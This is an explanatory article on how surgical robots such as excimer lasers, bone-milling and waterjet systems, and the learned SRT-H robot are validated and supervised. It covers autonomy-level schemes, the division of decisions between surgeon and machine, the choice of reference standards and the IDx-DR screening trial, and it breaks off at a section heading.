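# Validating and supervising surgical robots that act more precisely than surgeons can check

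## Why a surgeon cannot check a surgical robot action by action

Surgical robots hold and move instruments during an operation. *Surgery 4.0* (Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal, 2026) points out that most of what hospitals call robotic surgery is teleoperation, in which the robot reproduces the surgeon's hand movements and decides nothing itself. A smaller group of robots cuts, mills or vaporises tissue on its own while the surgeon supervises. Validating such a robot means showing with evidence that it does what its users and patients need under the conditions of use. Oversight means the arrangements that let people notice, stop, correct or withdraw it. Both are harder for many of these robots because nobody can watch each movement and say whether it was right.

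The excimer laser, which eye surgeons use to correct short sight, long sight and astigmatism, is a familiar example. In LASIK, the best-known operation of this kind, the surgeon lifts a thin flap on the cornea (the clear front of the eye) and the laser reshapes the tissue underneath with ultraviolet pulses. *Excimer laser 6th generation* (El Bahrawy and Alió, 2015) compared three commercial machines. Each pulse lasted 10 to 25 nanoseconds and removed 0.32 to 0.68 micrometres of cornea, at most about a hundredth of the width of a human hair. To correct five dioptres (units of lens power) of short sight, the lasers removed about 65 micrometres, which one of them did in 12 seconds.

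Current lasers fire 500 pulses a second. *Predictive Factors for Successful High Myopia Treatment Using High-Frequency Laser-In-Situ Keratomileusis* reports that a treatment at that rate takes 10 to 18 seconds, or roughly 5,000 to 9,000 pulses. A surgeon approving each pulse individually would have two thousandths of a second for each.

Another machine checks the pulses. The eye moves during treatment, so a camera tracks it and the laser corrects its aim. El Bahrawy and Alió judged an older tracker, which took 36 milliseconds to respond, too slow for a laser firing 700 times a second. About 25 pulses would land before the correction arrived. Newer trackers respond in two or three milliseconds. On one widely used laser, according to *A novel scale for anxiety-related fixation instability during laser in situ keratomileusis*, the system takes an image, processes it and confirms the eye's position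 with the next image before it releases the pulse. After the treatment, the surgeon gets a plot of where the pupil was during it.

The surgeon can measure the eye afterwards. *Comparison of Zeiss MEL90 and Alcon WaveLight EX500 Excimer Lasers* (Brandenburg, Sitto and colleagues, 2025) analysed US approval trials in which clinicians examined patients after a day, a week and a month, and then at intervals up to a year. They recorded how well patients could read a chart with each eye without glasses, and how far the eye's remaining refractive error was from the target. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, has benchmarks for the outcome that can be applied without judging individual laser pulses. At least half the eyes should come within half a dioptre of the target, and no more than 5% should lose more than two lines on the chart when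 tested with the best possible glasses.

### Too fine, too fast, or too opaque

Checking a surgical robot action by action can fail because its actions are too fine for a surgeon to perceive. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* that tremor usually limits an unaided hand to a precision of 40 to 100 micrometres at the instrument tip, while robots that filter out tremor reach 1 to 10 micrometres. The difference matters in eye surgery, where surgeons peel a membrane about one micrometre thick from the retina. Those robots are teleoperated, so the surgeon still chooses each movement, even if its smallest details are too fine to see. When the robot also chooses the movement, the surgeon has to check an action that they did not choose and cannot see properly.

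Surgeons also can't check each action because some robots act faster than people can react. A person takes about 200 to 250 milliseconds to react to an unexpected sight. Yang and colleagues want a future autonomous eye robot to pull its tools back within 200 milliseconds if a sedated patient moves. In that time, an excimer laser running at 500 pulses a second fires 100 pulses. A stop button is still worth having because it limits how much goes wrong, but it can't serve as a check on the action that prompted someone to press it.

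The robot is also opaque, so the surgeon cannot tell why it took an action. A surgeon may see a gripper move to the left, in good light and with plenty of time, and still not know whether the robot recognised the correct duct or responded to a shadow that resembled one. A movement made in response to a shadow might still be correct, but that would give no assurance that the next one will be.

Which of these problems applies depends on how the machine determines its movements. In programmed autonomy, the machine executes a plan using fixed rules and feedback control, without a learned policy (a policy determines what a robot does next from what it senses). Excimer lasers and bone-milling robots work this way. Their actions can be too fine or too fast for a surgeon to judge. Opacity is much less of a problem, because the surgeon can inspect the plan beforehand, and an engineer can read the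 code and trace afterwards why the cutter went where it did.

Learned autonomy means choosing movements with a model trained on demonstrations or by trial and error. Such a model is always opaque, but whether it moves too fast or too finely for a surgeon to check depends on the hardware. Current learned surgical robots are rather slow and work at a scale that people can see. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026) describes a policy that operated on live rabbits at five cycles a second, or one every 200 milliseconds, which is already about the limit of human reaction. If a learned policy drove an instrument as fine and fast as the laser, its opacity, speed and precision would each prevent a surgeon from checking its actions.

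### Judging an action and measuring its result

The result of an action can sometimes be measured even when the action itself cannot be judged. Most ways of validating these machines depend on measuring results. The excimer laser is a favourable example because vision is easy to measure and patients are willing to return for follow-up.

The time a surgeon must wait to learn the result varies widely, even within one operation. After a robot has milled a knee for an artificial joint, the surgeon fits trial components and tests the joint's balance within minutes. Standing X-rays at about a month show the leg's alignment, which is informative but does not establish whether the knee will still work in fifteen years. It takes years to learn whether the implant lasts, and Liow, Chin and colleagues (2017), in *THINK surgical TSolution-One® (Robodoc) total knee arthroplasty*, could still find little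 long-term evidence a quarter of a century after the robot's first use in surgery.

So someone has to choose which result counts and when to measure it. A trial's endpoint is the result it is designed to compare, such as a symptom score or the need for another operation. The reference standard is the measurement or judgement that people treat as the truth when they score a system. For the laser, an eye examination is a reasonably good reference standard. For a robot that clips a duct, it may be a surgeon's opinion of the finished work, in which case the evaluation again depends on human judgement.

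Measuring results has drawbacks that watching each action would not have, if watching were possible. Surgeons can measure the result only after the laser has removed the tissue. The measurement can lead to a second treatment, but a surgeon cannot put cornea back, and much of the benefit goes to later patients. The result also depends on factors other than the machine's work. El Bahrawy and Alió note that differences in wound healing limit how well surgeons can predict the outcome of laser treatment, so a poor result does not by itself show that the laser was at fault.

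Because a surgeon cannot check each action, engineers also test the machine apart from the patient. Verification means showing that a system meets its written specification, and it can catch faults that no surgeon would see. El Bahrawy and Alió report that in early excimer lasers, beam energy differed by an average of 11% between two series of pulses, which made the correction less predictable. One later model requires an energy test every two hours. But the specification may be wrong. A laser that removes exactly the programmed depth will pass verification even if the formula used to set that depth gives people the wrong correction, and only validation on eyes would reveal the error.

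### Three machines

Three surgical robots illustrate the range. They differ in how much they decide and do on their own, which engineers usually grade on a scale from 0 to 5, and at least as much in what a surgeon can see while they work.

ROBODOC, later renamed TSolution One, mills bone to receive an artificial joint and in 1992 became the first robot used in orthopaedic surgery. For a knee replacement, as Liow and colleagues describe it, the surgeon first spends 15 to 20 minutes planning on a CT scan, choosing an implant and fitting a virtual copy of it to a model of the patient's bones. In the operating room, the surgeon fixes the leg rigidly to the robot and records the position of landmarks on the thighbone and shinbone. The software uses these to line up the plan with the actual bones, a step called registration. The robot then makes all the cuts alone while the surgeon keeps control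 of an override button. The surgeon can see the open joint and the cutter, and can tell when the cutter is getting close to a ligament. But surgeons judge poorly by eye whether the new surface will leave the leg more than three degrees out of line, the margin they commonly use. Surgeons still divide the work with robots of this type in the same way. In *Does Resident Rotation Affect the Learning Curve of Active Robotic TKA?* (TKA is total knee replacement), the surgeon confirms that the registration fits and then supervises the milling to protect the soft tissue.

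AquaBeam removes tissue from an enlarged prostate with a high-speed jet of salt water. The FDA's 2017 summary of the device, reproduced in Innolitics' *AQUABEAM System*, describes the procedure. The surgeon uses live ultrasound from a probe in the rectum to identify the edge of the prostate, the neck of the bladder and other landmarks, then sets the angles and depth of the cut. A foot pedal starts the jet, and motors rotate the nozzle and move it lengthwise according to the plan. According to *At the cutting edge* (Khanna, Raison and colleagues, 2025), the machine cannot operate outside the limits the surgeon has drawn. During the cut, the surgeon follows its progress on ultrasound and through a scope in the urethra, and can adjust the pump's power. This view is better than the laser surgeon's, but it shows the cavity growing and hardly shows each sweep of the jet.

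AquaBeam is fully programmed, but its successor, HYDROS, has an optional learned component. The FDA (2024) clearance file describes software that marks the boundary of the prostate on the ultrasound image and places four landmarks along its length, which the surgeon may adjust. The FDA (2025) clearance covers an updated model. The surgeon may not know why the model put a landmark where it did, but this matters less than it would during cutting, because the landmark is stationary and large enough to see on a screen before any tissue is removed. How well this protects the patient depends on how carefully the surgeon checks the landmarks.

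SRT-H is an experimental robot that learned from demonstrations to carry out part of a gallbladder removal. Kim, Chen and colleagues tested it ex vivo, on pig organs outside the body (*SRT-H*, 2025). Hansen, Kim and colleagues later published its training data (*ImitateCholec*, 2026), which contain more than 18,000 demonstrations by people working a teleoperated robot. The demonstrations cover 17 tasks: grasping the gallbladder, placing three clips on one tube and cutting it, doing the same with the other, and returning to a home position after each clip or cut. People first dissect the tissue to expose both tubes, but they don't draw a plan for the robot to follow.

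In the robot shown on the project page *SRT-H* (2025), one model issues instructions in words based on the scene, and another turns them into arm movements. If the first model detects a mistake, it flags the mistake and issues a corrective instruction, such as to move the left gripper closer. A video on the page, played at five times real speed, shows the robot about to clip both tubes together and then correcting itself. A surgeon could follow all of this comfortably, and the designers want people to be able to step in with spoken corrections. The instructions help a supervising surgeon see what the robot is about to attempt, but they don't explain why the first model chose them or why the arms took one path over another.

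A robot can be more precise than a surgeon without having better judgement. Liow and colleagues report that the TSolution One bone mill cannot tell one kind of tissue from another. It follows its cutting plan, so if a tendon lies in the way, the surgeon must move the tendon or stop the machine. The eye surgeons in Yang and colleagues' article similarly think that, in a fully autonomous operation, assessing the surrounding anatomy and deciding what to do is harder than performing the act.

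Khanna and colleagues go further, arguing that surgeons rely on tacit knowledge, picked up through practice and never written down, which may be impossible for AI to replicate. This seems too strong as an objection to learned autonomy, since training on demonstrations can pass on skill that nobody has written down. The objection is stronger for situations that the demonstrations don't include. Hansen and colleagues excluded about a tenth of their pig organs for abnormal anatomy, such as an artery that branched or crossed the duct. This was sensible for a first dataset, but it left out the cases in which a surgeon would most need to stop and think.

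## Stating what the machine decides and what the surgeon decides

Suppose a robot mills a knee under a surgeon's supervision, and an X-ray a month later shows the leg four degrees out of line. The surgeon may have planned the implant at the wrong angle, the registration may have misplaced a good plan on the bone, or the cutter may have strayed. What engineers have to test depends on who chose the angle. If the surgeon chose it, engineers can compare the planned cut with the actual one, and a robot that accurately carries out a bad plan passes. If software proposed it, someone also has to show that the software's proposals are good.

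Validation therefore begins with writing down which decisions the machine makes and which the surgeon makes. If the surgeon is responsible for spotting a misplaced cut, there must be evidence that a person can spot one with the view and time available, just as there must be evidence of the cutter's accuracy. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add in *Toward Autonomous Clinics* that a clear division of roles lets staff record who started a task, who stepped in to rescue it and who remained accountable for the final decision.

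### Six levels of autonomy

The division of decisions between surgeon and machine is usually expressed as a single number, the robot's level of autonomy. *Medical robotics* (Yang, Cambias and colleagues, 2017) proposed six levels, modelled on those for automated driving. *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics* (Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues) later explained what levels 0 to 4 mean in an operating room.

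- Level 0, no autonomy. The surgeon alone controls the robot's motion, and the robot neither guides nor limits it. Attanasio and colleagues put the da Vinci, a teleoperated robot for keyhole surgery, at this level.
- Level 1, robot assistance. The robot guides or restricts the surgeon's movements but never takes over. Stryker's Mako does this during joint replacement.
- Level 2, task autonomy. The surgeon specifies a task, and the robot has control while it carries the task out. With AquaBeam, the surgeon marks the outline of the prostate and the waterjet removes the tissue.
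- Level 3, conditional autonomy. The robot works out how to do a task, the surgeon approves the strategy, and the robot updates it along the way. A suturing robot would be at this level if it found its own stitch points on live images instead of following a line drawn by the surgeon.
- Level 4, high autonomy. The robot plans a sequence of tasks and carries it out, replanning if necessary. A robot that planned a gallbladder removal from scans, then did all the dissecting, clipping and cutting under a surgeon's eye, would qualify.
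- Level 5, full autonomy. No surgeon takes part. Attanasio and colleagues knew of no relevant surgical robot at this level. Gumbs and colleagues argue that the heart pacemaker is there in all but name, since it senses, decides and acts for years with no clinician involved.

Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, use similar names in their Levels of Autonomy in Surgical Robotics (LASR) scheme, which grades both a robot's decisions and its actions. They applied it to 49 FDA-cleared robots and placed 42 at level 1, where the surgeon is in continuous control. A level-2 robot can run preprogrammed actions for a specific task. A level-3 robot can also generate a strategy for the individual patient.

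Only three robots reached level 3: one that proposes where to take prostate biopsies, one that harvests hair follicles for transplants, and TSolution One. AquaBeam was at level 2.

The two schemes differ even at their lowest levels. Lee and colleagues, like Gumbs and colleagues, count teleoperation as level 1, while Attanasio and colleagues count it as level 0. Lee and colleagues also give a grade of 2 to CorPath, a robot that steers guidewires through blood vessels and automates some of the movements, while Attanasio and colleagues discuss it under level 1. These small discrepancies could be a matter of labelling, but the disagreement over bone milling is harder to explain that way.

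### One bone mill, several grades

Lee and colleagues put TSolution One at level 3. Robots of this kind mill bone after the surgeon has approved a plan and registered the anatomy. In August 2026, Gumbs and colleagues called this milling a level-4 action on tissue. The two groups agree on what happens in the operating room but classify it by different features.

Lee and colleagues focus on where the plan comes from. They credit the robot for software that designs a procedure around the patient's anatomy, and note that the surgeon still reviews the strategy and decides whether the robot should execute it. Gumbs and colleagues focus on who alters the tissue. Once milling starts, the machine removes the bone instead of the surgeon, and they consider this decisive even though the autonomy is programmed rather than learned. They put the excimer laser at level 4 for the same reason. By that test,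 AquaBeam should also be at level 4, two levels above the grade both other groups give it.

The mill can also receive a lower grade. It fits Attanasio and colleagues' definition of level 2 if the surgeon's planning on the CT scan counts as specifying the task. It also doesn't meet their level 3 requirement to keep monitoring its surroundings and revise the plan during the task. It follows the cutting plan even when a tendon is in the way.

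Both accounts of the planning may be accurate. The surgeon decides where the implant goes, and the software turns that decision into a procedure for the robot. Whether the robot "generated the plan" then depends on whether a grader calls the decision or the procedure the plan.

The mill's autonomy can be rated even lower. Attanasio and colleagues distinguish automatic machines, which behave predictably and can make only small adjustments, from autonomous ones, which can replan when conditions change a lot. The mill seems automatic by that definition. Lee and colleagues report that the FDA has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" since 2015, to emphasise that the robots it clears have no autonomy because the surgeon directly and continuously controls the instruments. That description fits the mill poorly, because the mill makes every cut itself.

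Lee and colleagues' grade is more useful to someone testing planning software, and Gumbs and colleagues' grade is a better warning that the machine does the irreversible part. Neither grade helps much without the reasoning behind it. Gumbs and colleagues want people to declare, evaluate and supervise each tool's autonomy, and to be able to revise it. A bare "level 4" falls well short of such a declaration, because another competent group would write "level 3" for the same robot.

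### Four functions instead of one number

A technical report from the International Electrotechnical Commission, IEC/TR 60601-4-1, gives guidance on medical electrical equipment with some degree of autonomy. According to *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (Nagy and Haidegger, 2022), the 2017 edition describes autonomy through four functions: generating an option, selecting one, executing it and monitoring it. An option is a possible course of action, such as a position for an implant. Anyone describing a machine can state whether a person or the machine performs each function.

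The table below states what the machine decides and what the surgeon decides for each of the three machines, using Lee and colleagues' account and the descriptions in the previous section. The last row, added to the four functions, records the conditions under which the machine may act or, for the experimental SRT-H, under which researchers have tested it.

| | Bone mill (TSolution One) | Waterjet (AquaBeam) | Learned robot (SRT-H) |
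|---|---|---|---|
| Generate | Surgeon fits a virtual implant to the CT model; software designs the procedure | Surgeon identifies the landmarks and works out the cut on live ultrasound | One model proposes the next task in words; another produces the arm movements |
| Select | Surgeon chooses the implant and approves the plan | Surgeon sets the angles and depth | The first model, unless a person corrects it by voice |
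| Execute | Robot makes all the cuts | Motors move the nozzle and the jet removes tissue | Robot arms grasp, clip and cut |
| Monitor | Surgeon watches the cutter and the screen, with an override button | Surgeon watches the ultrasound and the view through the scope, and can adjust the pump | The first model flags mistakes; people watch and can step in |
| Conditions | Leg fixed to the robot; surgeon has confirmed the registration | Inside the limits the surgeon has drawn, after someone presses the pedal | Pig organs outside the body; people have already exposed both tubes |

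The "execute" row is much the same for all three systems, so a grader who looks only at who cuts the tissue would hardly distinguish them. They differ sharply in the "select" row. With the mill and the waterjet, a surgeon decides what will happen before any cutting starts. SRT-H decides during the procedure, one task at a time, and a person who disagrees has to object before the arms act.

AquaBeam's successor, HYDROS, has optional software that proposes the prostate's boundary and landmarks. Under Lee and colleagues' criterion, this might move HYDROS towards level 3, alongside the biopsy robot, whose proposed plan the surgeon can customise. A jump of a whole level would suggest a different kind of machine, although a jet still cuts inside limits that a surgeon has accepted. In the table, only the "generate" entry changes, so testers need new evidence on how good the proposed boundaries are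 and how often surgeons correct the bad ones.

The conditions row shows a gap for SRT-H. Hansen and colleagues kept abnormal organs out of its training data, so people had in effect checked each organ before the robot learned from it. In a hospital, somebody would have to make the same check on each patient, but the table doesn't assign that job to anyone.

Lee and colleagues object that IEC/TR 60601-4-1 concentrates on technical measures and neglects how people and robots work together. The objection is partly fair, because a manufacturer can write "surgeon" beside "monitor" without considering whether a surgeon could do the monitoring. With the excimer laser, for example, a surgeon can monitor the treatment as a whole but not each of its 500 pulses a second. This is a reason to fill in the row in more detail, stating what the surgeon watches for and how quickly they would have to respond,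 but not to go back to a single grade, which has no place for those details.

### "Surgeon-guided autonomy"

Manufacturers also have their own names for the division. On 6 November 2026 the implant maker Zimmer Biomet (2026) introduced "surgeon-guided autonomy", which it presented as a new category of technology. Health Data Management's *Zimmer Biomet wants what happens after knee surgery to shape the next* (2026) reports that two of the company's executives explained the idea at a conference later that month. Before an operation, software would use patient information to simulate the options. During the operation, equipment would assist with defined tasks under the surgeon's supervision. Afterwards, recovery data would show whether the patient was progressing as expected and would guide future plans. The presentation did not show that any single system can yet do all of this.

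The company promises to "transfer the burden, never the judgment". In terms of the four functions, this means the machine generates options and executes some tasks, while the surgeon selects. The promise is vaguer about monitoring, because supervision could mean following every cut or standing by with a foot on a pedal. If the surgeon keeps all the judgement, the surgeon also keeps the duty to notice when the patient no longer matches the plan. Jonathan Vigdorchik, an orthopaedic surgeon and the company's chief science, technology and medical affairs officer, said that the feel of the soft tissue can force changes even after careful planning. Health Data Management suggests judging a future system on whether it can recognise such a departure and give the surgeon a clear opportunity to intervene. That is a good test, but the company has not promised to meet it.

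The slogan also assumes that burden and judgement can be cleanly separated. Vigdorchik said that after about 10,000 cases he plans an operation partly by trying to remember how earlier patients did. Software that searched the records for him would lift that burden, but it would also decide which earlier patients count as similar, which is a good part of the judgement. Similarly, a surgeon who picks from a short list of simulated options doesn't see the ones the software left off.

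The word "autonomy" needs similar care. When Zimmer Biomet (2025) completed its purchase of the robotics company Monogram Technologies, it described Monogram's "semi- and fully autonomous" technologies as surgeon-guided. Zimmer Biomet's website explains that fully autonomous robots can perform defined surgical steps independently under a surgeon's supervision, which is roughly level 2 on the 2017 scale and far below level 5. Monogram's planned fully autonomous knee robot has permission for a trial in India, according to Fierce Biotech's *Zimmer Biomet inks $177M deal for Monogram and its hands-free orthopedic robot*. MedTech Dive reported that the robot would be hands-free and activated with foot pedals, so "surgeon-guided" need not mean that a surgeon guides the tool. The phrase is reasonable enough as a company's description of its own plans, but it covers too many arrangements for anyone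 to validate a machine against it.

### Do levels measure risk?

The Register's *Accept for a second that robot surgeons exist* (2017) said the 2017 scale was meant to help determine how much scrutiny a robot needs before it operates on people. The main objection is that a level of autonomy doesn't measure risk. Lee and colleagues accept that this is true of their own scheme, because risk depends on the procedure.

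In their results, the hair-transplant robot is at level 3, the same as the bone mill. CorPath, which cardiologists use to steer wires through blood vessels, is at level 2. A regulator who set the amount of scrutiny by level would examine the hair robot more strictly than the one working in the arteries, which seems backwards.

Nagy and Haidegger try to supply what is missing with two more scales, each from 1 to 5. One grades the surroundings, with rigid bone at 3, soft tissue outside the body at 4, and a living body with all its movement at 5. The other grades the task, with suturing at 4 and stopping acute bleeding at 5. SRT-H would move up the first scale if it went from pig organs on a bench to a patient, even if its level of autonomy stayed the same. The new scales are an improvement, but they measure difficulty, not risk. An easy cut beside a large artery can kill someone. Estimating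 risk requires knowing how often errors happen and how bad their consequences are, and no scale of autonomy or difficulty includes either.

Defenders of levels can reply that a level still determines who must be able to notice an error. Nagy and Haidegger draw the line between levels 2 and 3. At level 2, the surgeon has to recognise a problem and deal with it. From level 3 upwards, the system has to recognise the problem and either resolve it or ask the surgeon to take over, so the system's reaction time becomes important. This division applies whether the robot works on hair or arteries. Testers can use it to decide whether to concentrate on the surgeon's vigilance or the machine's ability to detect trouble.

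The reply works only if people agree on the level. If a hospital took Lee and colleagues' level 3 for the bone mill but applied Nagy and Haidegger's rule, it would expect the mill to recognise unexpected events. The mill can't tell a tendon from bone, so the surgeon has to notice the tendon, and the hospital could end up with nobody watching for it. Every procedure does need a decision about who must notice an error, but the "monitor" row has to record that decision by name, because a number from 0 to 5 is not reliable enough.

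### What a usable statement contains

A usable statement of autonomy covers a single task, because the division of labour may differ between tasks done by the same machine. It specifies whether a person, the machine or both generate, select, execute and monitor each important decision, and whose decision prevails when they share a function. For each foreseeable error, it lists who must notice the error, what they will see and how long they have to act.

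The statement also specifies when the machine may start and when it must stop or hand back control. Wu and colleagues list sensible triggers for handing back, including conflicting sensor data, falling confidence and a task that has moved beyond its agreed boundary. If the software changes, as it would under a scheme that feeds recovery data into future plans, the statement must identify the version it describes.

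For the milling step of a knee replacement, the statement might read as follows. The surgeon chooses the implant and its position, and the software works out the cuts. The robot makes the cuts without further approval, but only after the surgeon has fixed the leg in place and confirmed the registration. The surgeon must watch the open joint for soft tissue in the cutter's path, and move the tissue or stop the robot. The manufacturer would still have to supply how far the cutter travels after someone presses the override button and how far the bone can shift before the plan no longer fits. Testers could check every part of this, including whether surgeons see the soft tissue in time.

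The manufacturer should give the same statement to the regulator and to its customers. Lee and colleagues found three robots whose makers advertised machine-learning features missing from the FDA's summaries. A hospital that read only the summary would not have known to ask what those features decide.

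## Choosing what to measure the machine against

A manufacturer that has written down what its machine decides also needs a standard for judging whether those decisions are right. For software that marks the edge of the prostate, or a robot that picks out a duct to clip, experienced surgeons' judgments can serve as that standard as long as the machine is worse than the surgeons. Once the machine is better, many of its disagreements with them are the surgeons' mistakes but still lower the machine's score.

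### When the machine is better than the experts

Take a yes-or-no judgement, such as whether the tube in view is the one to clip. Suppose the expert is wrong in a fraction *e* of cases and the machine in a fraction *m*. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the machine is no likelier to slip on the cases that fool the expert. The two agree when both are right. They also agree when both are wrong, because a question with two answers has only one wrong one. So:

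agreement = (1 − *e*)(1 − *m*) + *em*

If the expert errs 10% of the time and the machine 2%, they agree in 0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.02 = 88.4% of cases. A perfect machine would agree with the expert in 90%. In a test of 200 cases, eliminating the machine's four mistakes would add about three agreements, a gain that random variation could easily hide.

If a machine is scored on how often it agrees with an expert who is wrong 10% of the time, a machine that is always right scores 90%. One that copies half of the expert's mistakes and is otherwise right scores 95%, and one that copies all of them scores 100%. A regulator who required 95% agreement would approve both machines that copy mistakes and reject the one that is always right. Robots such as SRT-H could realistically copy mistakes, because they learn from people's demonstrations. If the surgeons who grade the robot's work share the demonstrators'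 training and habits, they may well approve the mistakes it learned.

Knowing how often experts agree with each other helps a little. Two experts with independent 10% error rates agree in 82% of cases, so a machine that agrees with them 88% of the time may be more accurate than they are. But a machine that imitates the experts, including their mistakes, could get the same score.

Clinicians' error rates can be well above 10%. *Foundational Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Utilizing Ophthalmic Images* (Abramoff, Cunningham and colleagues, 2021) reports from earlier studies that different clinicians assess the same patient differently in 30 to 50% of cases, and that the same clinician, assessing a patient twice, gives a different answer in 20 to 30%. If these were yes-or-no judgements with independent errors, 30% disagreement would mean that each clinician was wrong about 18% of the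 time, and a perfect machine would score only about 82% against one of them.

Experts are more accurate than machines on some questions, and there their opinion is good enough to identify a bad machine. In *Real-world evaluation of an OCT-based AI decision-support system*, clinicians and software both judged whether wet macular degeneration, an eye disease, was active. The clinicians matched a panel of senior graders in 93.2% of cases and the software in 85.5%, so the panel's opinion was a precise enough standard to show that the software was worse. Expert opinion becomes a less reliable standard when the machine's error rate falls to about the experts' own.

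### Four standards compared

Testers of surgical machines have four main kinds of reference standard to choose from.

| Standard | Speed | Cost | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical measurement: tracking, CT after the operation, test phantoms | Seconds to days | Moderate to set up, then low for each case | A wrong plan; errors that the measuring device shares with the machine |
| Expert panel | Days to weeks | Specialists' time for every case | Mistakes the experts share; anything the images or video don't show |
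| Patient outcomes | Days for bleeding, years for implant survival | High, because staff must follow patients up | Other causes, such as healing, later treatment and how ill the patients were |
| Outcomes compared with the best existing treatment | As slow as the outcome itself | Highest, because it needs a second group of patients | Which of the machine's actions made the difference; treatments that improve during the study |

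Physical measurement doesn't depend on anyone's opinion and can detect much smaller differences than the eye can. Engineers can also measure the machine's work on a test phantom, an object that stands in for the patient, before the machine touches anyone. But the robot's own tracking can miss a faulty registration. A CT scan after the operation would reveal the fault because the scan doesn't rely on that registration. Neither measurement shows whether the plan was good for the patient, and in a trial of the bone mill, greater precision did not lead to better outcomes.

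A panel is more reliable than one expert as long as its members make different mistakes. If three experts each err independently 10% of the time, their majority vote is wrong in only 2.8% of cases, and a perfect machine would score 97.2% against it. Voting does not correct mistakes that all three experts share, such as those they learned from the same textbook.

Panels must also choose what to grade. Surgeons commonly score each other from 1 to 5 on qualities such as dexterity, depth perception and handling of tissue. Nagy and Haidegger argue that the evidence behind measures of surgical skill doesn't carry over to machines, because researchers choose measures that rise or fall with a surgeon's experience, and a robot has no years of practice to compare them with. For example, slow movement can be a sign of hesitation in a surgeon, but in a robot it may only reflect a low speed limit. To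 find out which measures track quality in robots, researchers would need to test a population of different robots, which nobody has. This is a strong objection to grading a robot's movements but a weaker one to grading its finished work, because a tester can check whether a clip has closed a duct regardless of who or what placed it.

Patient outcomes come closest to measuring what people want from an operation, but they can be misleading because they also depend on how difficult the cases are. Nagy and Haidegger give the example of a beginner who takes only easy cases and rarely loses a patient, while an expert who accepts the sickest patients loses more. A robot's outcomes would also look better than they should if a hospital used it only on patients with normal anatomy.

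Evaluators can judge a surgical robot by comparing its outcomes with those of the best existing treatment, without knowing the right action at each step. This works only if similar patients receive each treatment, ideally by random allocation. Abramoff and colleagues give an example from the diagnosis of clots in the lungs. A new test is acceptable if fewer than 3% of the patients it clears have a clot in the next three months, because that is the risk after a clear result from the best established test.

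A good score against experts is no substitute for measuring patient outcomes. The FDA cleared software for helping radiologists read mammograms based on a study showing high accuracy compared with radiologists. When researchers later looked at women screened in ordinary practice, those whose radiologists used the software had worse outcomes.

### The IDx-DR trial

The developers of IDx-DR, which is diagnostic software rather than a surgical machine, also had to deal with unreliable experts. The software checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the eye's blood vessels that can cause blindness, and indicates whether a primary-care clinic should refer the patient. No doctor reviews the answer, and according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the manufacturer assumes the liability.

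*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary-care sites in the United States. After four hours' training, clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took four pictures of each patient's eyes. Certified photographers then widened the pupils with drops and used a different camera to take stereoscopic pictures that covered more than twice as much of the retina. They also made cross-sectional scans by optical coherence tomography (OCT), which shows swelling directly.

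The second set went to a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin, where three experienced readers graded each patient's photographs on an established severity scale and the majority decided the grade. The readers did not know IDx-DR's results. An outside company locked the software before the trial and kept the results from the manufacturer until the end.

Of the 819 patients with usable results from both IDx-DR and the reading centre, 198 had more than mild disease according to the reading centre. IDx-DR found 173 of them. After the planned statistical modelling, its sensitivity (the share of diseased patients it detected) was 87.2%, and its specificity (the share of the others it correctly cleared) was 90.7%. The targets agreed beforehand were 85% and 82.5%. The trial did not prove that sensitivity exceeds 85%, because the 95% confidence interval ran from 81.8% to 91.2% and the formal test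 was against a floor of 75%.

Scoring IDx-DR against ordinary eye examinations would have given very different results. In three earlier studies, ophthalmologists looking into the eye with a lens and light found 33%, 34% and 73% of the cases that the same severity scale identifies. At 33%, they would have found about 65 of the trial's 198 cases, and at least 108 of IDx-DR's correct detections would have counted as false alarms.

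The trial was also a harder test than an earlier one in the laboratory, where an almost identical version of the software had reached a sensitivity of 97%. One of its overall accuracy scores there was statistically indistinguishable from a perfect algorithm's, given how much the experts varied. But those experts had judged the same flat photographs as the software, so its score could not fall for missing disease that the photographs didn't show. Abràmoff and colleagues think the trial's wider stereoscopic pictures explain part of the drop to 87%, along with its novice photographers and less selected patients.

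Even the reading centre's readers, working from photographs, identified only six of the 19 patients whose OCT scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina. IDx-DR flagged 16 of the 19 for referral, though it may have been reacting to other signs of disease.

### Ranking the standards

Three years later, Abramoff and colleagues ranked reference standards for diagnostic AI in four levels.

- Level I is the patient's outcome, or a grading or biological measurement that researchers have validated against outcomes. An independent reading centre does any grading of disease, and there are published figures on how consistent the results are and whether they drift over the years.
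- Level II is an independent reading centre with the same published figures, but no validation against outcomes.
- Level III is a group of independent experts who vote or settle their differences, without seeing the software's answers, using the same kind of image as the software.
- Level IV is everything else, including a single reader.

The standard used in the IDx-DR trial ranked highest because long studies had linked its severity grades to later loss of sight. Abramoff has financial interests in the company that makes IDx-DR, which may explain why the ranking favours the kind of test IDx-DR passed. But the reasoning holds up, and the laboratory result shows what happens at level III, where graders and software share a blind spot. Competitors have also turned to reading centres. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*,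 used one to test another screening system in more than 1,200 patients.

Experts still have to choose the standard. Macular degeneration, a different disease of the retina, has several competing grading systems. Domalpally, Chew and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Standard for Validation of Age-Related Macular Degeneration Screening Algorithms*, put the choice to a panel, with 11 members taking part in each of the two main rounds. The members agreed on one system as level I, partly because it predicts who will develop late disease. They could not agree on whether OCT alone is enough to identify changes in pigment. Their opinion still shapes the test, but it is open to inspection and supported by evidence about patients, which is better than treating each expert's unexplained verdict as the truth.

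Choosing a standard still leaves open how good the machine has to be. Abramoff and colleagues cite a survey in which four-fifths of paediatricians wanted a test for streptococcal throat infection to catch at least 95% of cases, which no feasible test could do.

Abramoff and colleagues left autonomous surgery out of their ranking, but the levels apply to it reasonably well. One surgeon's verdict on a video of SRT-H would be level IV, and the verdict of a panel that watched the same video without knowing who operated would be level III. An independent laboratory's CT measurements of knee alignment would be roughly level II, and would rank higher if someone validated the alignment angle against patients' outcomes.

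### A physical check that missed most failures

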